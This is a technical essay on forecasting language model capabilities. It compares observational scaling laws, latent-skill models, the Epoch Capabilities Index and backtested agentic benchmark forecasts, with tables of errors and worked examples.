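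The table gives the typical error on the stronger models in percentage points. I calculated it as the square root of the mean squared error that Ruan and colleagues report.

| Task | Training compute | PC-1 alone | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Persian QA | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |
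| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 14 | 7 |
| GSM8K, with self-consistency | 19 | 15 | 7 |

With three components, the law predicted every task more accurately than training compute did, usually with errors two or three times smaller. These are good results for tasks that people had thought unpredictable. The errors of 11 and 13 points on arithmetic are still large enough to matter if a decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold.

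The results are much less encouraging when PC-1 is used alone as a single general measure. On subtraction, its forecast was off by 60 points, and on unscrambling words it predicted performance less accurately than compute did. The small share of the variance that PC-1 leaves unexplained contains much of the information needed to forecast performance on these tasks.

The chain-of-thought curves show how a technique can become more useful as models improve. At the compute of the smallest Llama-2 model, the fitted curves give 6% without chain of thought and 17% with it. At the compute of the largest, they give 17% and 61%, so the gain grows from about 10 points to 44. Self-consistency adds only another 5 points at the larger compute. A developer who tested chain of thought only on weak models might have concluded that it helps little.

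However, compute predicted the average chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of harder BIG-Bench tasks, better than the components did, with an error of 6 points rather than 10. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removes noise, which fits Owen's finding on aggregate scores. The law also missed by 31 points when predicting how well models write words in the phonetic alphabet. Ruan and colleagues think their benchmarks may not have covered the abilities this task requires.

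They had to choose where to divide weak models from strong ones, so they also tried many other dividing lines. Predictions from three components had lower errors overall than predictions from compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons, which covered the four emergent tasks and two ways of dividing the models. The exception was Persian QA with the models divided by compute, where PC-1 alone did best. When very few models score above zero, a curve with fewer fitted parameters is probably safer.

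### Predictions made in advance

Researchers who already have all the scores can adjust their method until it works, even without meaning to. Ruan and colleagues guarded against this by preregistering their predictions. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B, from eight families.

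The formulas remained fairly accurate in the updated results, which include the new models. The typical error was 6 points on unscrambling words (compared with 11 for compute), 6 on Persian QA (14 for compute), 11 on subtraction (25) and 10 on multiplication (35). For GSM8K with chain of thought, the error was 8 points, compared with 21 for compute.

This is the best evidence for the method so far, but it covers only one of the two steps in a forecast, predicting task scores from a model's components. Ruan and colleagues calculated the components of Llama 3.1 405B from its actual scores on the standard benchmarks, then used the formulas to predict its scores on other tasks. A forecast for an unbuilt model would also have to predict the components, which would add error. All the models in the test came out before September 2024, so few, if any, were trained to reason at length before answering,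 as developers now train some models to do.

Ruan and colleagues also fitted the law to newer and harder benchmarks. Its errors were 3 points on GPQA's science questions, 5 on the hardest MATH problems and 4 on BBH, compared with 5, 11 and 16 points for forecasts from compute. But they chose benchmarks on which some existing models already scored above a trivial level, so these results give little evidence about forecasts from the flat start of the curve. They ran a similar test on the agentic benchmarks AgentBench and AgentBoard.

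A researcher with a new task can save money by running it on a subset of the 47 models, if a rough forecast is enough. Ruan and colleagues looked for small groups of model families whose components covered the full range of abilities. With 12 models chosen this way, the error for chain of thought on GSM8K was 11 points, compared with 7 for all 47 models and 23 for one random selection of 12.

### Predicting from model size and data

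Ruan and colleagues' law needs the target model's benchmark scores. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to remove most of this requirement. Their method, also called Sloth, replaces the components with a few latent skills, which nobody observes directly and which the researchers estimate together with everything else. Each skill depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

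skill = a_f + b₁ · log(N) + b₂ · log(D) + b₃ · log(N) · log(D)

A sigmoid with a floor for guessing then converts the skills into benchmark scores, much as before. All families share the three slopes, and only a_f differs between them. It captures data quality and anything else that makes one family more efficient than another. One small model is therefore enough to estimate a family's a_f, and the formula can then predict the scores of larger models in that family before anyone trains them.

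The shared skills also reduce the number of parameters to estimate. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 30 families, Sloth has 159 parameters, compared with 396 for a set of compute curves with a separate starting point for every family on every benchmark.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by hiding the scores of all but the smallest model in a family and predicting them. Sloth often beat the alternatives, including one that predicted principal components from compute. It roughly matched or beat a version that used size and data but treated each benchmark separately, which suggests that summarizing benchmarks with shared skills loses little information. In another test, they predicted the programming score of Llama 3 70B with decent accuracy without using any of that model's scores.

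Sloth also helps explain why total compute is a rough guide. It labels its three skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, and finds that reasoning depends mainly on model size. Under its formula, the best use of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for reasoning is a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 0.18 trillion tokens. For instruction following, it is 0.7 billion parameters and 7.8 trillion tokens. I wouldn't take these figures literally, because the token count for reasoning seems to be at the bottom of the range the data allowed. But two models trained with the same compute could clearly have quite different strengths.

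Sloth's main limitation is that it usually still needs one model from the family. Its most accurate version also replaces the sigmoid with a small neural network, which can follow the existing data closely but may fail on a model unlike any of the others.

An overlapping team, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), developed the idea further in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They treat a family's efficiency as a random draw from a bell curve, and model how widely scores scatter around their expected value. This lets them forecast a range (a prediction interval) instead of a single number. They also prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, provided the model is correct.

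Cai and colleagues criticise Ruan and colleagues for using a separate coefficient for each pair of model family and benchmark, which they say leads to poor predictions. The criticism seems fair for predictions from compute, but it doesn't apply to the step from components to a task, where all families share the same β and α. Kearns's comparison suggests that latent factors may still summarise the scores better than PCA does.

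### What a forecaster assumes about a new task

Anyone who applies the law to a new task assumes that the task draws on the same abilities as the benchmarks behind the components. If it doesn't, the forecast can fail, as it did for phonetic writing. A forecaster can partly check this assumption by measuring how far existing models lie from the fitted curve, but this check won't detect an ability that only stronger models have.

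The forecaster also assumes that the score follows a sigmoid. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to predict task scores from a model's loss. A straight line fitted the transformed scores closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. They studied loss rather than capability factors, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but a task with an irregular curve would be hard to forecast with either method.

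*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks level off as models grow and others get worse. A neural network that learned the shape of the curves from data had an average error of 2.0 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for sigmoid curves. The sigmoid is a reasonable default, but more flexible methods can improve on it, at least when there are many past results to learn from.

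Finally, the forecaster assumes that the relation between the standard benchmarks and the new task will stay the same. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in training data. If a model's training data includes questions from the standard benchmarks but not from the new task, its components will be too high and so will the forecast. If developers train for the new task itself, the forecast can be too low. According to earlier research cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), such training can make scores look more predictable while also making them depend partly on when a model came out. Scores also depend on elicitation. Ruan and colleagues mostly used simple prompts, and a model with better tools or more computing time could score well above a curve fitted without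 them.

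## Extending the scale to models that do not exist yet

To forecast what a model that doesn't exist yet can do, a forecaster first has to extend the capability factor into the future. PC-1 is badly suited to this because it is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, none of which can exceed 100%, so it has a maximum too. In the earlier table of five invented models, the highest PC-1 was 2.5, and a model with 100% in knowledge, maths and coding would have a PC-1 of about 5.8. If the highest PC-1 grew by 1.5 a year, a straight-line forecast would pass 5.8 in just over two years and then give values that no model could reach.

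Once the leading models have maxed out a benchmark, it adds almost nothing more to their PC-1 scores, so those scores rise more slowly even if the models are improving as fast as ever. A forecaster could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress.

### Ways around the ceiling

In theory, taking logits before extracting the factor removes the maximum, but it can't recover the information lost to saturation, just as it can't for a single benchmark.

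Replacing old benchmarks with harder ones adds information, but the new table of scores produces a new PC-1 with a different zero and different weights. A value of 2 on last year's scale therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 2 on this year's, and the forecaster is left with several short series of values instead of one long one. Running the old models on the new benchmarks would link the scales only weakly, since most old models would score close to zero.

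Chatbot Arena uses questions from its visitors instead of a fixed set. Each visitor asks a question, compares answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many game points. The ratings have no maximum, because a new model can always beat the current leader. However, they measure which answers people prefer, and voters may prefer a well-presented answer to a correct one. The site also needs a steady supply of voters.

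*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, also rates models, but uses benchmark scores instead of people's votes. Chess websites rate puzzles as well as players, and a player gains more for solving a hard puzzle than an easy one. The paper treats benchmarks like these puzzles and estimates the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. The method is cheap because it uses scores that other people have already collected.

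### Fitting ability and difficulty together

Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark gets a difficulty D on the same scale. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope α differs between benchmarks and reflects how much their tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a short stretch of the scale, so α is high and the benchmark saturates quickly.

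The method can compare models that haven't all taken the same benchmarks. In an invented example where every benchmark has a slope of 1, model X scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a medium one, while model Y scores 70% on the medium benchmark and 10% on a hard one. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0, X's capability is 2.2, the logit of 90%. The logit of 20% is about −1.4, so the medium benchmark's difficulty is about 3.6. By the same reasoning, Y's capability is about 4.4 and the hard benchmark's difficulty is about 6.6. X never took the hard benchmark, but the equation predicts that it would score about 1%.

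Real scores are inconsistent with one another, so no values of C, D and α fit them all exactly. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that minimise the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping every model with three or fewer scores. This is only 19% of the 6,802 possible scores. PCA would need a guess for each missing score, but this fit leaves them out.

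Taking logits of both sides gives logit(score) = αC − αD, a one-factor model in which C is the factor and α is the benchmark's weight. This method differs from extracting a factor from logits because the researchers measure errors in the scores rather than in their logits. For benchmarks with the same slope, a small change in C moves a score near 50% almost nine times as far as a score near 97%. A model's estimated capability therefore depends mostly on the benchmarks where it does neither very well nor very badly, and a lucky answer on a saturated benchmark hardly matters.

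The equation alone doesn't fix the scale, because infinitely many sets of values would fit the data equally well. If C = 2.65, D = 3.2 and α = 4, then α(C − D) is −2.2 and the score is 10%. Adding 10 to both C and D changes nothing, because only their difference matters. Halving C and D while doubling α also changes nothing, since 8 × (1.325 − 1.6) is −2.2 as well. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and the size of a unit, which Ho and colleagues did by giving Winogrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should then score 50% on Winogrande, the same as random guessing, because each question has two possible answers.

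The same increase in capability can produce very different relative gains on different benchmarks. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation gives them scores of 83% and 93% on Winogrande, and 0.2% and 10% on the benchmark used above, which has a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.2.

This scale has no maximum, but it depends on having hard enough benchmarks. If a model scored 100% on everything, raising its C would always improve the fit, and only the penalty on large values would keep the estimate finite. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because most models still score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty. If so, forecasts for these benchmarks will tend to predict progress later than it happens.

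### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it builds from 41 benchmarks and updates continuously. It stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the original paper, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because the data have changed since the paper.

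Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, so a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% better than a model with 130. In principle, a gain of 10 points is the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, though its practical value may vary. To make the numbers more concrete, Epoch AI publishes a fitted S-curve for each benchmark, which readers can use to look up the expected score at any ECI. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort had an ECI of about 142 in Epoch AI's data. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

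The table shows some of the models that set a record when they came out, using data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by convention |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by convention |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
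| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Newer models have since passed these. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. Hong (2026) tested both successors on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. The index is built from benchmarks, which can leave out a lot of what makes someone good at a job.

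Because all the values are estimated together, new scores for one model can change the values of others. Llama 3-70B had 119.1 points in Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025 and 122.6 in the September 2026 data. The earlier analysis also included some older models, which may account for part of the change. A forecaster checking an old prediction should therefore recompute the old values along with the new ones, or a shift in the scale could look like an error in the forecast.

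Developers can also inflate their models' scores on the index by training for the benchmarks behind it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who release their models' weights do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

### Two steps from a date to a score

The forecaster begins by fitting a line through the capabilities of the leading models against their release dates, and reads off a value for some future date. They then put this value into the S-curve of the task. If C₀ is the best capability today, g is the yearly gain and t is the number of years ahead, the forecast is

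score = σ(α(C₀ + g·t − D))

Ho and colleagues estimated that g rose by 0.55 units a year among models that set a new record at release (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The invented benchmark has a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.2. A model at today's best capability of 2.65 scores 10% on it. The leading model should reach 3.20 in a year and score 50%, then reach 3.75 a year later and score 90%. The table also gives forecasts for the two ends of the confidence interval.

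| Yearly gain | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 62% | 96% |

The same equation can also estimate when models will cross a threshold, which matters more for safeguards. Under the middle estimate, they reach 50% after 12 months, and the ends of the interval give about 10 and 15 months. A developer who needs a year to prepare would want to start now.

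These ranges include only the uncertainty in g, but the S-curve also has errors. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, capability and difficulty together explain on average 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A forecast of the best model's score on a programming benchmark therefore depends partly on which company builds the model.

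For this reason, the researchers recommend the two-step forecast mainly for benchmarks with few results. If a benchmark has plenty of its own scores and doesn't follow the general factor closely, they think extending those scores directly may work better. Judging how well two-step forecasts have done in practice requires comparing them with real agentic scores, which can also be used to translate capability into the length of tasks that models can complete.

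### How stable the trend has been

A straight line is only useful if the rate of progress stays roughly constant, and the rate seems to have changed at least once. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend at one point, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. In the invented example, after one year the slower rate would give 31% and the faster rate 64%. That gap is wider than the confidence interval, which assumes a single trend throughout.

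The method for detecting an acceleration raises many false alarms. It counts a twofold speed-up as an acceleration, and the real data fell just short of that. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, but it could usually detect a real twofold speed-up within two to three months.

A later analysis by Epoch AI on the ECI scale gave a similar result. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the bend on 8 April 2024. The 90% intervals are wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

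The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after that interval had ended. The method may be partly responsible for the mismatch. The two pieces of the line have to meet, so they can't show a sudden jump, and the closest fit to one is a bend that starts before it. When Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models, the line for reasoning models started almost 5 points higher.

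Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes by how well they would have predicted later data. The researchers fitted each shape to the early models, measured its error on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. The shapes ranged from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best across the ECI, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Progress was about two to three times faster on the line for reasoning models. Several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so the data don't yet show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. These two possibilities would lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

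A single straight line best fitted a fourth measure, which was built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on this measure from before the reasoning models, so a change in the trend would have been hard to see. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much. A forecaster who applies the faster trend to persuasion or laboratory work is assuming that progress sped up as much there too.

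Forecasts made before the pace changed would have been too low. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They deliberately chose a difficult date for forecasting, just before reasoning models arrived, so the small error is fairly encouraging. The error is larger over a longer period. In the September 2026 data, the line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year and gives an ECI of about 144 when extended to June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5.

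The trend estimated in late 2025 has been much more accurate so far. It predicts a gain of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, this rate gives about 161 in June 2026, slightly below Claude Fable 5's value. Epoch AI now estimates the rate for reasoning models at 14 points a year. But ten months is a short test, and the start and end points are both record-setting models.

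Epoch AI also publishes a range in which it expects the next record to fall. It refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. For 12 November 2026, the central value is 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. The width of this interval equals about eight months of progress at the current pace. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is within the range for any date that autumn. These intervals don't account for another change of trend, which is probably the greater risk for a forecast several years ahead.

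The trend could change if growth in compute or progress in methods sped up or slowed down. Within three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rises by about 0.39 units for every tenfold increase in training compute. They then estimated that better methods alone would raise the capability of leading models by about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed the same. The remaining 0.25 units of the yearly trend would take about 4.5 times more compute every year. If companies stopped increasing compute, leading models would score 27% on the invented benchmark after a year instead of 50%. These figures are very rough, since the estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. AI systems that help with AI research could also make methods improve faster, and the forecast would then be too low.

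### Whether compute sets a stable limit

Dates have no direct effect on capability, so forecasters would prefer to use compute if its relation to scores stayed the same from one generation of models to the next. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests whether it does, examining how high a score developers can attain with a given amount of compute after they have finished refining a model. The study used about 5,000 existing models and evaluated another 2,400, all with published weights.

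Each benchmark has its own S-curve relating scores to the logarithm of compute. The curve is fitted near the top of the scores rather than through the middle, so that 98% of models should fall on or below it. This reduces the influence of badly trained models, whose scores are a poor guide to what is possible. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA.

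The researchers divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR (a test of reasoning about stories), the share of newer models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more than the intended 2% of newer models exceeded the curve, especially in the earliest comparison. The same happened on IFEval, but to a lesser degree.

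Four of the six benchmarks were stable, but the test was fairly easy. The two percentage points refer to the share of models under the curve, and a model above the curve can exceed it by any amount. Even a flat line that ignores compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Each comparison also looked just one period ahead, at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. A forecast for a larger model would have to extend beyond that range.

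The 2,400 additional models extend the test to releases up to March 2026. The old curves mostly still marked the upper limit, again with the hardest MATH problems as the main exception. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on those problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers may have trained the newer small models on far more text, so models of the same size may have used different amounts of compute. Still, the larger gain on MATH fits the pattern on the ECI, where the acceleration also shows up in mathematics.

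In the same study, the top three components explained about 95% of the variance in scores, but only PC-1 clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues needed all three components for their most accurate predictions. A forecaster can measure PC-2 and PC-3 once a model exists, but has no comparable trend for projecting them before that. Forecasts for unbuilt models therefore have to rely mostly on the general factor, even for tasks where the other components matter a lot.

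## How well the factor predicted agentic scores

On an agentic benchmark, a model uses tools over many steps instead of answering one question. Most of the scores behind capability factors come from single questions, and success on those may not carry over to longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Two models with almost equal scores on single questions can therefore perform very differently as agents, although real agents can often notice and fix mistakes.

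### The test on AgentBench and AgentBoard

In a 2024 study, Ruan and colleagues tried to predict agentic scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied tasks. They predicted only the weighted average on AgentBench and the average success rate on AgentBoard, not scores on individual tasks. The models included open ones, such as Llama-2-Chat, and closed ones, such as GPT-4. The researchers calculated the models' capability components from seven of the eight standard benchmarks, leaving out XWinograd. They had no compute curve to compare with because the companies hadn't published compute figures for the closed models.

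To simulate a forecast, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark, fitted the sigmoid to the rest and predicted the missing scores. The predictions were close for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, even though the models used for the fit had scored much lower.

The test was very small, with two held-out models on AgentBench and one on AgentBoard. If these were a tenth of the models, there were only about 20 models for AgentBench and 10 for AgentBoard. The curve has at least four parameters to fit, so a close prediction could be largely due to luck. The target was also an average over many tasks, which is usually easier to predict than the score on a single task. The results suggest that agentic ability rises with general capability, but there are too few of them to estimate the typical error.

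HumanEval, the programming benchmark, had a large fitted weight for both AgentBench and AgentBoard. General knowledge (MMLU) also had a large weight for AgentBench, as did mathematics (GSM8K) for AgentBoard. The weight on programming is fairly believable because it recurs across both collections and agents often work by writing code or commands. If it's right, two models with the same general level can differ as agents because one programs better.

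### Backtests on 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They worked at MATS, a research training programme, and Apollo Research, which studies risks from AI models. Unlike Ruan and colleagues, they wanted to predict the performance of the best model at a given time rather than a typical one, because the best model determines which tasks AI can automate and which new risks appear.

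Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict a benchmark score. Each starts from either the release date or the training compute and predicts the score directly, through PC-1, or through the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers. The methods with a middle step use a straight line followed by a sigmoid, like the two-step forecasts on Epoch AI's scale. The team fitted the line only to models that set a record, but the sigmoid to all the models.

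Pimpale and colleagues also adjusted the compute figures. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Its training compute then overstates its ability. For each model, the researchers calculated the smallest amount of compute that should reach the same loss, and used that instead.

The data covered 38 models with Arena ratings and six non-agentic benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, GPQA, MUSR, MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted them to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. When they predicted a benchmark from PC-1, they left that benchmark out of the PCA so that the factor wasn't computed partly from the scores it was predicting.

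They began with the sigmoid alone, using each new model's actual PC-1, rating, compute or date. The typical errors over all the models, as root mean squares, were:

| Predictor | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 6.8 |
| Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

This supports using a capability factor, and PC-1 did well even without the other two components. But, as in Ruan and colleagues' preregistered test, the models already had scores on other benchmarks. The errors for the complete routes, which also have to predict the middle step, were measured only on record-setting models:

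| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicted PC-1 from the date and then the score from PC-1. Its error was about a third lower than that of predicting the score directly from the date. The middle step probably helps because the direct method can use only the few record-setting models, while the sigmoid from PC-1 to the score can be fitted to all 38. Weaker models help to show where the curve bends.

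Forecasts from compute through the Arena rating were the least accurate, even though a straight line between compute and rating fitted the leading models well. All four straight lines in the study had an R² (the share of variance a fit explains) of at least 0.91, but a close fit to past models does not guarantee accurate forecasts for later ones.

I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points. Very few models set records, and some test periods lasted only about two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

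### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agentic benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, and Cybench contains cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench tests machine learning research engineering, and a score of 1 on it equals the level of human experts.

The forecasts used the Arena rating rather than PC-1 because almost every leading model has a rating, while many lack some of the scores PC-1 requires. They therefore test the two-step idea, not the factor itself. PC-1 and the rating each explain 74% of the variance in the other, so they are related but not interchangeable.

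The forecasts also depend on elicitation, the effort put into tools, prompts and computing time to draw out a model's best performance. For the low-elicitation forecasts, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple agent on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The agent had a command line, Python and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecasts, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple agent and 62.2% in the best public one. For RE-Bench, the researchers had scores that METR had obtained for eight models without much elicitation.

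The last column of the table gives the date at which they expected a score of 90%, or of 1 on RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date of 90% (or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | High | 66% | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | December 2026 |

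The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was slightly too high. Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was still among the best published results in January. An error of about six points after most of a year is good, and it is smaller than the same method's average error of 9.5 points in the backtests.

The forecast date was also quite accurate. The central estimate was that the best score would pass 90% in March 2026. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by mid-June 2026, which Digital Applied (2026) describes as independently confirmed, so the best score passed 90% no more than about three months after the central estimate. However, the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so the actual date was likely to fall within it.

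The low-elicitation forecast was 20 points too low. SWE-bench's maintainers also test models in a minimal agent that has only a command line, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% there. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation in January 2026, but on these figures it was only about seven. Developers had probably trained the newer models to do much of what elaborate agent software used to do for them, such as checking their work and trying again.

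Even the successful forecast is hard to interpret, because SWE-bench Verified was compromised. According to Epoch AI's review *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores and the second lowers them, so we can't easily tell how models would have scored on an uncompromised benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues predicted the published score fairly well, but that score is an imperfect measure of how well models fix software.

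The Cybench forecasts also look too low, though the comparison is less direct. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 76% of the challenges with ten attempts at each. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them with 30 attempts. The high-elicitation forecast was 66% for January 2026 and did not reach 90% until December, though the interval for that date began in April.

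A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten, so these results don't prove that a forecast for one attempt was wrong. But Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their two Cybench forecasts were close together, probably because few people had yet tried hard to raise Cybench scores. The "high" forecast for Cybench therefore assumed much less elicitation than the one for SWE-bench Verified.

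The RE-Bench forecast is the hardest to score because METR has since concentrated on the length of tasks that models can complete, rather than on RE-Bench scores alone. The forecast's 95% interval for reaching expert level also ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it would have been of very little use to a developer deciding when to have safeguards ready.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. They had fitted them almost entirely to models that improved mainly through larger training runs, and hadn't accounted for models that use more computing time to reason about each task. The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified still proved accurate, but the low-elicitation forecast did not.

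### From capability to task length

Another way to test a capability factor is to compare it with METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and models work on them as agents.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between a model's capability C on their scale and the logarithm of its time horizon. In minutes, the result is

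time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 corresponds to about three hours. The horizon doubles whenever capability rises by log(2)/3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This fits with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling when the index launched.

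Ho and colleagues fitted the line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when they used only scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They could run the same test on only 18 of the 38 single benchmarks, because the other 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. The median R² for those 18 was 0.62. Six of them had a higher R² than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six had more than 13 models, and a high R² can easily arise by chance with so few.

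SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than giving every model the average horizon. This is the oddest result, because the benchmark seems closer to METR's tasks than most. Part of the reason may be that outside scores on the same benchmark often come from different agents. Pooling many benchmarks makes the prediction less dependent on any one of them.

The test shows that the scale contains more information about task length than a typical benchmark does, but it is a weak test of forecasting. Ho and colleagues chose the models at random, so they had already fitted the line to some of the newest models when they checked it. Both measures also rise steadily over time, and anything else that has grown steadily since 2023, such as the number of AI companies, would correlate with the time horizon too.

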